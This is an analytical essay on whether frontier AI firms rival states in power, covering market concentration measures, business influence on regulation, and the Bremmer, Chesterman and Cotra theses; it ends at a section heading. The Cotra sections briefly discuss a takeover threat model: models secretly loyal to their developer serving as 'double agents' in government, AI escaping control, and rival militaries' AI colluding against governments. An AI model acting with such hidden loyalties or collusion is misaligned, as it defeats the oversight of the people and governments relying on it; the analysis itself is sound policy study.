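# Regulating AI firms whose market power rivals that of states

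## What it means for an AI firm to rival a state

The leading AI firms are the few companies that train frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. In late 2024 the highest-ranked of these firms were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and they relied on a few suppliers of cloud computing and chips, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Governments have begun to write rules for these models, and the rules raise the question, older than AI, of whether a government can still make a company obey once that company is very rich and very hard to replace.

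The question is about external regulation, meaning binding rules that a body outside the firm's control sets and enforces. This excludes a company's own safety policy, which the company can rewrite, and voluntary accords, which nobody can enforce.

*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) starts from the premise that AI developers are coming to rival sovereign states in political, economic and technical power. The technopolar thesis goes further and holds that technology firms have become geopolitical powers in their own right. "Rival" can mean that a firm is as large as a country's economy, that it holds powers like a government's, or that it can refuse what a government demands. The ability to refuse matters most for regulation, and a firm can have it without the size or the government-like powers.

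### Market power and how to measure it

Market power is the ability to set prices or terms without losing enough customers to make the move unprofitable. A developer with ten close competitors has little of it because its customers can leave when it raises prices, while the only maker of a chip that every developer needs has a great deal. Market power is hard to observe directly, so competition authorities usually start with concentration, which is how much of a market's sales a few firms account for.

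The common yardstick is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To compute it, take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares. For a market that four firms split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight. The leader in this example has 40 percent of sales but contributes over half of the index. A pure monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 here.

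US authorities use the index to screen mergers. *Guideline 1* of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, issued by the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), classes a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A market of five equal firms has an index of 2,000, and one of six has 1,667. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or creates a firm with more than 30 percent of the market. The merging firms then have to rebut the presumption. The rise equals twice the product of the merging firms' shares, so if the two smallest firms in the example merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points, to 3,400.

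The threshold is a policy choice. It stood at 1,800 from 1982 until the 2010 guidelines raised it to 2,500, combined with an increase in the index of more than 200, and the 2023 guidelines lowered it again (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The second Trump administration kept that version. *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) quotes the reasons given by Andrew Ferguson, Trump's appointee as FTC chair, who wanted stability and thought a rewrite would be slow and expensive. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still treated the 2023 guidelines as in force in October 2026. Wohlleben also doubts the test itself, suggesting that a presumption based only on the change in the index may better catch mergers after which the merged firm raises its prices.

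### Why frontier AI tends to concentrate

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024; final version in *Economic Policy*, 2025) gives a detailed economic account of why the frontier-model business may end up with few firms. It starts with economies of scale. Before a developer can sell anything, it has to pre-train a model by running vast quantities of text and other data through a very large number of chips. This costs the same however many customers the model gets, and serving one more customer costs little. For Google's Gemini Ultra, in 2023, the computing alone cost an estimated $130 million, which is $130 per user with a million users and $1.30 with a hundred million. The firm with the most users can therefore undercut the others, or keep its prices and spend the difference on the next model.

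AI developers benefit from economies of scope. One model can edit text, check computer code and give health advice after some fine-tuning. This further training adapts the model to a particular job and is comparatively cheap, so a developer can enter a new line of business without paying to develop the model again.

The fixed cost of training a frontier model has been rising. Over the fifteen years before Korinek and Vipra's paper, the computing power used to train frontier models grew about fourfold a year, and spending on it about threefold. The number of firms the market can support depends on how fast that cost rises relative to the income available to cover it. If the cost of a competitive model triples in a year while the industry's income, before training costs, only doubles, the market has room for a third fewer firms. Korinek and Vipra do not claim to know which will rise faster.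 Much of their argument depends on the answer, because a market that grows as quickly as its training costs need not end in monopoly.

Scarce inputs make it harder for new firms to enter the market. Chip manufacture needs highly specialised techniques and very expensive plants, so supply does not easily catch up with demand. In February 2024, the bank Wells Fargo estimated that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips used for most AI training. That share alone produces an HHI above 9,600. Experienced researchers are also scarce and prefer employers with plenty of chips and good colleagues, so a newcomer often has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leading firms. Companies with large online platforms also hold data that others cannot train on.

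Cloud companies have also invested in AI developers that use their services. By late 2024 Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI, under a partnership that had made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Amazon had both invested in Anthropic, and Google's cloud business was Anthropic's preferred provider. Google also designs chips, rents out computing and trains the Gemini models. A cloud company that both funds and supplies a developer has leverage over it, and the two may also be competitors. A test designed for mergers largely fails to cover such investments and partnerships. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI and signed a licensing deal worth $650 million, without buying the company.

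Korinek and Vipra find only a partial likeness between the AI market and the digital platform markets that tipped to one winner after years of losses for everybody. A person gains little when other people use the same chatbot, so the network effects that entrenched the platforms are weak here. A lead in user data may not last either. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who has shown that lagging firms can catch up if extra data soon stops helping. But they also identify a force that platforms lacked. A lab whose internal models are better at programming can build its next model sooner, so its lead grows if progress does not become harder too quickly.

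The AI market did not appear to be moving toward monopoly in 2024. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technological lead. By November 2024, sixteen labs had models that outscored the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard based on user votes. xAI had entered the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. So a few firms can take most of a market's sales and still have little power over prices, at least while they are competing for the lead.

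The measured shares also depend on which companies are counted as one firm. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's own products took 39 percent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft's took 30 percent and Google DeepMind's took 7 percent. If OpenAI and Microsoft are counted separately, these three shares contribute 2,470 points to the index. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and counting the two companies as one seller with 69 percent raises the figure to 4,810. The estimate for chips has a similar weakness, because it counts graphics processors and leaves out the different kind of chip that Google designs for itself. For cloud computing, the contracts and stakes may be more informative than shares of sales, because they determine which developer gets capacity and on what terms. Chips were by far the most concentrated layer in 2023 and early 2024, but these shares are too old to show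 how concentrated the industry is at the end of 2026.

### Comparing firms with countries

Comparisons between firms and countries usually measure a company's market value or revenue against a country's gross domestic product (GDP). Singh and Reuel write that Google, Amazon and OpenAI are valued at more than the GDP of many small countries. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) ranks Alphabet 54th among countries by GDP, based on the company's yearly revenue of $183 billion.

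GDP, revenue and market value measure different things. GDP is the value a country's producers add in a year, which is what they sell minus what they buy from other businesses to make it. Revenue does not subtract those purchases. Market value is measured at one moment rather than over a year. It is the price investors put on all the profits they expect a firm to make from then on.

Alphabet, a listed company, reported revenue of $183 billion in its published accounts. If, for illustration, it paid half of that to other businesses for inputs such as electricity, content and advertising space, its value added would be about $92 billion. Value added is the figure comparable to GDP. By that measure, Alphabet would still match the output of a small country, but it would rank well below the 54th place suggested by comparing its revenue with countries' GDP.

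Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their comparison conservative, arguing that market value would have made their case stronger. Market value would have given a larger number, but it compares poorly with GDP, which measures only one year's output. OpenAI was valued at $157 billion in October 2024. A country with a GDP of $157 billion produces roughly that much every year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a permanent yearly flow of that size is worth $157 billion ÷ 0.05 = $3.14 trillion, twenty times OpenAI's valuation. The valuation was itself extrapolated from the $6.6 billion that investors paid for about 4 percent of the company.

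A completed funding round provides firmer evidence than many reports about private companies' finances. These companies need not publish full accounts, and reporters often rely on unnamed people for news of their revenue or of a round still under negotiation. The reported revenue is often a run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a year, rather than the amount booked over a year. Rankings that mix such figures with national accounts look more exact than they are.

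The comparison can also understate a firm's power, because a government does not control its country's whole GDP. If the state in a $157 billion economy collects a third of it in taxes, it has about $52 billion a year, and much of that is already committed to pensions, schools and salaries. A company's managers have more freedom to move money to a dispute that matters to them. In a dispute about regulation, the useful ratio is what the firm can spare for it to what the opposing agency has to spend, which GDP and market value don't measure.

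### Economic size and state power

An AI firm as large as a state would still lack the powers that distinguish a state. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly over the legitimate use of force. States also raise money through taxes, without anyone agreeing to a purchase, and make laws that bind people who never signed a contract. They control the territory on which data centres stand. *Sovereign AI* (2025) points out that only governments formally hold the authority to enforce sovereignty over AI. A company can sue a government or refuse to serve it, but it cannot arrest an official or repeal a statute.

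By the nineteenth century, the British East India Company had a private army and a structure of government, and it collected taxes, as Singh and Reuel recall. No leading AI firm has comparable powers, so by this standard none rivals even a small state. Most scholars of the subject do not predict that one will. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, expect public and private power to become entangled, with simultaneous cooperation and conflict, but do not expect technology companies to replace states. Coroado, whose study of Europe's rules for digital services Singh and Reuel discuss, also thinks replacement unlikely but adds that great wealth may let firms capture political power, subdue it or at times ignore it.

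Rivaling a state's power is a lower bar than being a state. Max Weber defined power as the probability that one party can carry out its will despite resistance. By this definition, whether a firm rivals a government depends on the dispute. A firm with no army can rival a government over one rule, if it can block or safely ignore that rule, and still lose to the same government over the next.

### Four channels from market power to resistance

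Political scientists distinguish two kinds of business power. Instrumental power is influence a firm exerts on purpose, through lobbying, donations, lawsuits or hiring officials. Structural power is influence it has without lobbying, because the state depends on its investment or services. The political economist Susan Strange used "structural power" more broadly, to mean the capacity to shape the frameworks within which others act. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) applies her idea to AI and locates structural power in finance, supply chains, standards and cloud platforms as well as in the ownership of models. Srivastava and Bullock add discursive power, roughly the ability to influence how people think and talk about an issue. Firms can turn market power into resistance through four channels, most of which combine these kinds of power.

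Political spending is the most visible form of this power. Singh and Reuel count AI companies among the most powerful political lobbyists. Wealth is one reason to expect this, and market concentration is another. Suppose a proposed rule would cost an industry $1 billion, split in proportion to sales. In a market of a hundred equal firms, each would lose $10 million and would prefer that the others pay for the campaign against the rule. In a market of four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the leader would lose $400 million, so it has reason to pay for a campaign by itself. The money need not come from monopoly profits. AI developers in 2024 earned thin margins but had billions from investors. If the spending leads a regulator to serve the industry instead of the public, the result is regulatory capture, which theorists of capture also cite as an argument against having a central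 regulator at all.

A firm can also threaten to withhold a product or move its investment. In February 2021 the Australian government proposed a law that would make platforms pay for news. According to Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, and Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site, before the sides reached an agreement. The episode shows that the companies had leverage in a negotiation, but not that they could have ignored a law.

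A firm uses instrumental power when it openly threatens a government. Its power is structural when officials soften a rule without being threatened, because they expect investment to leave. Korinek and Vipra place the European Union in this second position, because none of the four top-ranked labs was an EU company and burdensome rules might drive foreign ones away. As evidence, they note that Google and Anthropic both released early models later in Europe. This is weaker evidence than the Australian case, since the delays may only reflect the time compliance takes.

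Whether a firm's threat to leave a country works depends on what the firm and the government would each lose. The firm compares the cost of obeying a rule with the profit it would give up by leaving. The government compares the harm the rule prevents with the loss of the service. Market power matters because a departure hurts the public much less if a competitor offers a close substitute. The firm's position also depends on whether it faces a host state or its home state. In a host state, where it only sells or operates, leaving may take little more than switching off a service. Leaving its home state is harder because its headquarters and main assets are there, and it cannot move a data centre.

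A state's dependence on a firm's services is a separate source of leverage for the firm, because it exists even if the firm has no wish to leave. AI companies supply governments with surveillance systems and military technology. Singh and Reuel rightly argue that this strengthens the state, but it also makes the supplier harder to punish. A ministry that suspends a supplier disrupts its own work unless other suppliers could take over. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes the problem at its worst in the Global South, where a government may have formal authority over digital systems that run on infrastructure it does not control. For richer countries the evidence is often indirect. Singh and Reuel cite Singapore, where the technology industry made up 17.7 percent of GDP in 2024, but that figure covers a whole sector and is weak evidence of any one AI developer's leverage.

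The remaining channel is superior information. A regulator needs to know what a system can do and how it was built, and the developer knows far more about both. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. Most labs had published their findings on model design fairly freely before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but competition ended that. An agency that wants to build its own expertise also has to recruit against some of the best-paying employers in the world. Korinek and Vipra report that 73 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2022, up from 21 percent in 2004. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* warns that under such conditions, authority can be "formally asserted and practically unverifiable".

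Concentration makes the information gap worse. With only two or three similar firms, a regulator has little against which to check any one company's account. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without release, widens the gap further because outsiders may not have seen the most capable system. The gap also strengthens the other channels of influence. For example, a legislator who cannot tell whether a rule would drive investment abroad has to rely on the word of the firm making that threat.

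## The view that AI firms are outgrowing governments

Some writers believe that power is moving from governments to the leading AI firms, and that existing institutions are poorly placed to reverse this shift. The political scientist Ian Bremmer bases this view on the infrastructure that technology firms own. The law professor Simon Chesterman points to the decisions about AI that firms make on their own authority. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra focuses on the power one developer could gain once AI speeds up AI research, and her argument does not depend on how obedient developers are today.

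### Bremmer's technopolar thesis

Bremmer, who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, published "The Technopolar Moment" in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) defines a technopolar order as one in which the largest technology companies rival states as the main players in international affairs, and power comes from control over data, algorithms and servers instead of territory and armies.

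These companies run a growing share of the networks, cloud services and payment systems that economies and governments depend on. They also set the rules for the digital spaces where people spend more and more of their time. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer calls this sovereignty over a realm where states have limited power. He argues that earlier corporate giants, such as the East India Company, still had to work in physical space and through governments.

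Bremmer's main example is what happened after rioters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, payment companies cut him off, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that the rioters had used to organise. He says Congress and the courts were powerless to respond. He also recalls that Microsoft discovered the 2020 Russian hack of US government agencies before the government's own cyber agencies did.

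The Microsoft case is good evidence that firms can have better information than governments. The Capitol case supports Bremmer's view less than he thinks, because the companies were deciding whom to serve and he cites no law that required them to decide differently. Acting before a government does is different from disobeying it. Bremmer concedes that the servers, data centres, money and people behind the digital world are all in territory that states control, and that the firms' takeover of state functions is partly a policy choice.

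In 2023 Eurasia Group concluded that governments could regulate AI effectively only if they gave the major technology firms a formal role in making the rules. That would bring the firms' expertise into the process, but it would also make it harder to call the regulation external, since the companies would help write the rules that bind them.

Bremmer revised the thesis in 2025. In 2021 he had thought that firms might displace governments, or that states might reassert control over a fragmented internet. *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* reports that both trends had since grown stronger. His main example of firms' growing power is the war in Ukraine. After Russia invaded in 2022, Elon Musk's company SpaceX kept the country online with its Starlink satellites. Months later Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. Musk refused because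 he feared escalation, and according to Bremmer even the Pentagon could not change his mind.

Musk's refusal is stronger evidence than the Capitol case, because one man turned down a specific request from a government at war. It also fits the account of market power, since Ukraine would have needed Musk's consent less if another company had offered a comparable network. But Bremmer mentions no binding order, so the episode does not show what SpaceX would do if its home state issued one.

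Bremmer thinks AI has increased the firms' lead over states because only a few companies have the data, computing power and staff to build advanced models. He adds that rules for today's models would be out of date before they took effect. That is a problem for rules that describe particular models or techniques, but much less so for a duty to report serious incidents or admit inspectors, which can stay the same from one model to the next.

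Meanwhile, states were pushing back. The US government banned exports of advanced chips and spent billions moving supply chains home, and China brought its technology sector under control. Some American technology leaders who had once hoped to escape the state responded by trying to capture it. Bremmer says this is partly because frontier technologies can no longer grow without state support. Musk spent nearly $300 million helping Trump win back the presidency in 2024 and then received wide authority over the federal government. Bremmer now fears that corporate and state power will fuse in the United States, while companies in China serve the Communist Party.

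The revision weakens the claim that firms are outgrowing governments, because a company that needs the state's support cannot easily defy it. But it does not improve the outlook for regulation. A firm whose owner helps run the government has little reason to defy it, and the public can no longer assume that the government wants to regulate the firm. In *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026), Bremmer argued that neither the companies nor the US government could govern AI alone. According to the summary of *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (August 2026), he thought almost nobody was governing it.

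### Chesterman and the "silicon sovereigns"

*Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) suggests that the most important divide in the politics of AI may be between public and private power. Commentators usually describe those politics as a contest between the United States and China, or as a gap between rich and poor countries. The *American Journal of International Law* published the essay in January 2026.

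Part of his evidence is that machine learning of the kind behind ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked. In 2021, the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. If a government neither builds frontier models nor funds the people who do, it has to learn about them from the companies.

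People can believe that AI firms are outgrowing governments without wanting stricter rules. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Segal agrees that private labs increasingly rival states in power and reach, and finds that the labs hold most of the knowledge about the models' strengths and weaknesses. Yet he wants the US government to build close relationships with the labs and warns that overstepping would slow innovation.

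In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), Chesterman argues that rules are lacking because the users who have an interest in restraining the companies have hardly any leverage, while the companies, which do have it, have no interest in limiting their own profits. Governments could supply the leverage that users lack, but outside the European Union they have hesitated to pass new laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. When they have tried to apply existing antitrust and intellectual property law, the companies' lawyers have outmatched theirs.

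Chesterman (2026) extended the argument later that year in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance. Maas often writes about what "we" should do, and Chesterman objects that this word hides who holds the power. Private firms decide what to build, how fast to build it, which safeguards to add and when to release it. His example is the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. In it, the states committed themselves to making their legislation on digital technology comply with international law, but only called on technology companies to respect human rights.

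He finds similar examples in national policy. In January 2025, the Biden administration adopted controls on the weights of certain advanced models, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. Worries about cybersecurity later led it to provide for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, but participation was voluntary and the benchmarking process was secret.

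These examples show that governments mostly do not make the important decisions about frontier AI, but they are weaker evidence that governments could not. A president who abandons his predecessor's rule has exercised state power, even if the companies welcome the result. Chesterman acknowledges that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves. His narrower claim, about who makes the decisions now and how weak the incentives are to change that, is hard to dispute.

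Another worry is that very few people control the firms. In *Oligarchic sovereignty* (2025), a collection of six essays by Atal, Taggart and colleagues, Maha Rafi Atal points to a share structure, common among technology companies, that gives founders controlling stakes other investors cannot easily dilute. A founder can therefore pursue political aims at the expense of profit. Fines and the loss of a market deter a company less if the person in charge is willing to bear the cost. Atal also describes some technology owners as aspiring sovereigns who want territory of their own.

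Their success so far has been modest. In 2021 the governor of Nevada proposed letting technology companies run their own local governments, with taxes, courts and school districts, if they bought at least 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion. The public reaction was hostile and he soon backed down. In the same collection, Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler argue that states often conscript technology firms for their own purposes.

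### How one company could overpower a state

Bremmer and Chesterman describe a gradual shift. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thinks a much more sudden one is possible. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, June 2026) first argues that societies will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Developers already use AI to find and repair software flaws because AI can now discover so many of them. Auditors may need it to detect fast and subtle fraud, and the police may need it against armed drones. Cotra expects that every military would eventually depend on AI to defend its country against the others.

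A government can depend on AI without depending on one company, since it could switch suppliers if it distrusted one. For about two years before the essay, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other on the capability trends that Cotra considers relevant, and she calls ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable.

She thinks this could change when AI does much of the work of AI research, because each better model would then help its developer build the next one sooner. The critical point, which she calls AI research parity, comes when removing the AI systems from the research would slow progress more than removing all the people. She argues that a company a few months ahead at that point has a good chance of quickly developing AI vastly more powerful than its competitors' systems. Its lead could still be only a few months, but companies would make much more progress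 in that time than before.

Progress could be this fast because software can be copied. Cotra and Piper write in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that once a lab has AI that can fully replace its staff, it could multiply its workforce 100,000 times and perhaps develop vastly superhuman systems within a year.

At that stage, neither ordinary institutions nor other companies' AI may be able to defend against the leader's system. If the leader were Anthropic, for example, people might have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude. The leading company could sell its AI to the government, whose police and armed forces would come to depend on it. A model with a hidden loyalty to the company or its chief executive would then be like a foreign double agent in every office. Or the company could keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons. Cotra thinks it plausible that such weapons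 would threaten the US military if progress is fast enough.

Cotra's argument about companies holds even when the AI does exactly what its developer wants. She also fears that AI could escape human control, and discusses a scenario in which the AI systems of rival militaries cooperate against both governments.

A government might step in before a company could overpower it. In the comments on Cotra's essay, a reader named Linch thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely, with the executive branch gaining control over the values that developers give their models. That would prevent a company from overpowering the state, but it would concentrate the same power in the executive branch. Officials would also have to notice the company's growing power in time, which is harder if it uses its best models only internally.

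### What a 12-week lead is worth

A simple formula shows why the speed of progress matters so much. Suppose that capability doubles every D weeks and that a follower is L weeks behind. The leader's system is then 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower's. With a lead of 12 weeks:

- If capability doubles every 16 weeks, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(12/16) = 2^0.75, or about 1.7.
- If capability doubles every 2 weeks, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(12/2) = 2^6 = 64.

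The figures are illustrative, as are those in the table, which adds a shorter lead, a longer one and an intermediate speed.

| Lead | Doubling every 16 weeks | Doubling every 8 weeks | Doubling every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 12 weeks | 1.7 | 2.8 | 64 |
| 26 weeks | 3.1 | 9.5 | 8,192 |

The factor rises from 1.7 to 64 gradually after progress speeds up. Suppose the leader goes from doubling every 16 weeks to doubling every 2, and the follower makes the same change 12 weeks later. The leader is ahead by a factor of about 10 after 6 weeks and 64 after 12. The factor then stays at 64 because both companies are improving at the same rate, and it grows further only if the doubling time keeps shrinking or the follower falls further behind. Rivals and regulators would therefore have about three months to react, but the gap would grow sixfold in the first half of that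 time.

The formula holds only under strong conditions. Both companies must follow the same path of growth, with the follower a fixed number of weeks behind. But the follower might copy published ideas, hire the leader's staff or learn from the leader's products. If that cut a 12-week lead to 4 weeks, the factor at the faster speed would fall from 64 to 4. Growth must also continue for long enough without reaching a limit. Finally, it must make sense to speak of capability doubling. A score on a test with a maximum of 100 cannot keep doubling, and there is no agreed meaning of "64 times as capable".

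Even a large speedup in research does not directly give a firm power over a state, because weapons have to be built and tested. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra separates several views of what happens after AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists. In a fast takeoff, software improves itself to a superhuman level within months, and the resulting AI needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. In a slow takeoff, the acceleration must wait until machines can also do the physical work of making chips and the other equipment AI needs, so the change takes years and people outside the companies see it coming. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, because automated research may raise the pace of progress only modestly or just keep it from falling.

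Cotra thinks this disagreement underlies most of the others about AI risk. Under the fast view, a six-month lead could become a centuries-long lead in weapons. Under the slow view, the leading firm would still gain a great deal, but a government would have years to notice new factories and decide what to do about them. If the sceptics are right, a firm could not overpower a state in the way Cotra describes, but the more ordinary forms of dependence that concern Bremmer and Chesterman would remain.

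### Whether a lead would last

The history of the industry gives little support to the idea that leading firms keep widening their lead. OpenAI's clear lead of 2023 did not last, and by late 2024 many labs had surpassed the original GPT-4. This is evidence that competitors can match an older model. It is weaker evidence of how close they were to the best current models, because OpenAI had also improved its own.

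Rankings such as the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from models' results on many tests, give more direct evidence of whether one company is pulling ahead. If different companies keep taking first place, none of them has a secure lead. But these rankings can include only models that outsiders can test. A company that kept its strongest model for internal use could lose first place while still having the best model, which is the situation that worries Cotra.

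Her argument requires only that some company be a few months ahead when progress speeds up, so the close race of recent years is compatible with her prediction. But the close race also suggests that research results spread quickly between companies. If they spread as quickly during a takeoff, a lead of months might shrink to weeks. The strongest reason to doubt this is that developers could keep their results secret. A developer whose AI does the research would have fewer employees for a rival to hire, and it would not need to publish or sell anything.

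Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer another safeguard. A government with enough computing power could use one without needing a supplier's continued consent. Cheaper models from abroad can also reduce dependence on the leading American firms. In July 2026 Bremmer noted that many startups were using Chinese models because they were cheaper and increasingly competitive. This is good evidence that buyers in the ordinary market have a choice. For defence, the relevant measure is how far the best available alternative lags behind the leader, and the table shows why a lag that seems harmless now might not remain harmless. A government relying on a model 26 weeks behind would face a system about 3 times as capable if capability doubled every 16 weeks, and over 8,000 times as capable if it doubled every 2 weeks.

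Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which AI could make any research progress without people, a lower threshold than parity. Before she published the June essay, she judged that AI agents clearly made AI companies more productive but had probably not reached adequacy. If the people disappeared, she thought, the agents would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She expected adequacy within the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and then massive acceleration. These are one researcher's forecasts, and she would not have been very surprised to learn that AI was already adequate.

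Measures of how much work AI does inside a company can easily mislead on this point. Suppose that programming takes 40 percent of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project now needs 60 + 4 = 64 percent of the original time, so research moves about 1.6 times as fast. If AI capability had been doubling every 16 weeks and progress sped up in proportion, capability would now double about every 10 weeks. A firm with a 12-week lead would then have AI about 2.3 times as capable as its rival's, instead of 1.7 times.

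Research would have to become eight times as fast to get from 16 weeks to 2. That is impossible if more than an eighth of the original time goes to steps that AI cannot shorten, such as waiting for large experiments to finish on a limited number of chips. A workforce 100,000 times as large would still have to share those chips. Supporters of a fast takeoff can answer that better researchers would need fewer and smaller experiments. The size of this bottleneck is therefore one of the main things to measure, and outsiders can learn little about it from a company's share of AI-written code.

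### Cotra's remedies and their cost

Cotra sees two problems with trying to keep one company from dominating by making sure that several always have equally capable models. This would be difficult to arrange precisely, and it would work against the models' safety, because a tighter race leaves each company less slack to make its AI follow human intentions and to build controls in case it does not.

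A company's lead over its competitors could make it dangerous, but it also gives the company time to work on safety. A company 12 weeks ahead, unlike one that is a week ahead, can delay its next model by 10 weeks and remain in front. It may not use the time this way, however. According to the introduction to Robert Wiblin's podcast interview with Cotra, recorded in October 2025, AI companies planned to redirect resources to alignment and security when their research became dangerous, but none had committed to redirecting a specific share of its AI labour. The introduction warns that competitive pressure at that moment could be irresistible.

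Cotra is more interested in two other measures. The first would require an AI company to let anyone buy any model it used internally. Governments could then defend themselves with the same model the company had, and competitors could use it in their research, so the company could not build up a secret advantage.

The success of such a law would depend on timing. If capability doubled every 2 weeks, a company that delayed sales by 8 weeks would be using a model 16 times as capable as the one it sold. The law would also have to cover price and quantity, since a company could otherwise charge more than any customer would pay, or sell little access while running a vast number of copies itself. Some models may be too dangerous to offer to every buyer. The company would then have to stop using them internally, or the law would need an exception for approved buyers such as governments, which would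 give someone the power to choose the buyers.

Compulsory sale would also help competitors catch up, which would bring back some of the pressure that makes a close race unsafe. But it might ease that pressure too, because a company would gain less by rushing to build a model it had to share.

Cotra's second measure would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do otherwise. The measure aims to prevent a company from misusing its technical lead without reducing that lead. If its models refused to help it seize power illegally, the company would lack the workforce to do so.

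The second measure protects the public only as well as the law does. Many harmful uses of a very capable system might be legal because no legislature had foreseen them, and a company that operates in many countries is subject to conflicting laws. Obeying the law would offer little protection if a government captured by the company's owner could rewrite it, which is the danger in Bremmer's revised thesis. Developers would also need to know how to make a model reliably obey the law, including in situations that never came up in training.

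Both measures require a third party to verify compliance, as Cotra acknowledges. To verify compulsory sale, the third party would need a complete list of the models the company uses internally and a way to confirm that customers received the same ones. To verify obedience to the law, it would have to examine how the company trained its models and look for hidden loyalties. It is uncertain whether outsiders can do this. The verifier would also need to be in place before research accelerated, because a few months of negotiation over access could take up the whole period in which its findings would matter.

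Another reader of the essay, Nate Sharpe, asked whether it would be better to avoid reaching AI research parity at all. That would remove the choice between a dominant company and a reckless race. But someone would have to stop every leading developer, including those in other countries, before they reached parity, and Cotra says that even adequacy, a lower threshold, would be hard to recognise. A government able to stop them all would already be more powerful than the firms.

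## The view that states keep the upper hand

Other writers think governments already have more power than the firms, and doubt only that they will use it. The law professor Anu Bradford (2026), in *Comment la technologie redessine l’ordre mondial*, grants that technology companies have more economic and political influence than most states, and almost unlimited money for lobbying and lawsuits. But in her view they can resist a law for a time and must eventually obey it. They cannot complete a merger that the authorities oppose, refuse to pay a digital tax or offer a service that a country prohibits. She repeats the political scientist Stephen Walt's question about which will still be around in a hundred years, Facebook or France.

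A state can outlive a company and still fail to govern it while both exist, so the easy answer to Walt's question does not show that states keep the upper hand. A better argument starts from the location of the resources these companies need.

### What a state can reach

As Bremmer concedes, a leading AI firm's data centres, money and staff are all inside some state's borders. States can arrest its executives, freeze its bank accounts and tax its profits. They can also require a licence for the chips it buys or, under emergency law, seize its data centres.

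Singh and Reuel add electricity to the list, citing an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres worldwide will need about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. That is an average draw of roughly 108 gigawatts. Nobody can hide consumption on that scale, and a state that owns the grid can cut a firm off or threaten to. In the United States, private utilities own most of the grid, so the government would have to work through regulators or emergency orders. A firm that builds its own power station still needs land, fuel and permits.

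These powers are strong but crude. Switching off a data centre also stops the service for every hospital and ministry that uses it. Most regulatory disputes are about something much smaller, such as whether a company tested a model properly before release, and few judges would let a government seize a building over that. A state also has less control over a trained model than over the machines that run it, because someone can copy the model's weights to another country. Whoever receives the copy still needs a large number of chips to serve many users.

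The law professor Kristina Daugirdas argues in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* that private bodies help write international rules only as long as states let them, and that states often take the work back. Her example is the International Accounting Standards Board, founded by professional associations from ten countries. By 2010 more than a hundred countries had adopted its standards, and critics objected that a private body with little accountability was in effect making law. A state-controlled board now monitors it. Daugirdas expects the same to happen with AI, and cites the Pentagon's designation of the developer Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The accounting case supports her argument, though accountants had less to lose from supervision than AI developers do.

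### How states use network hubs

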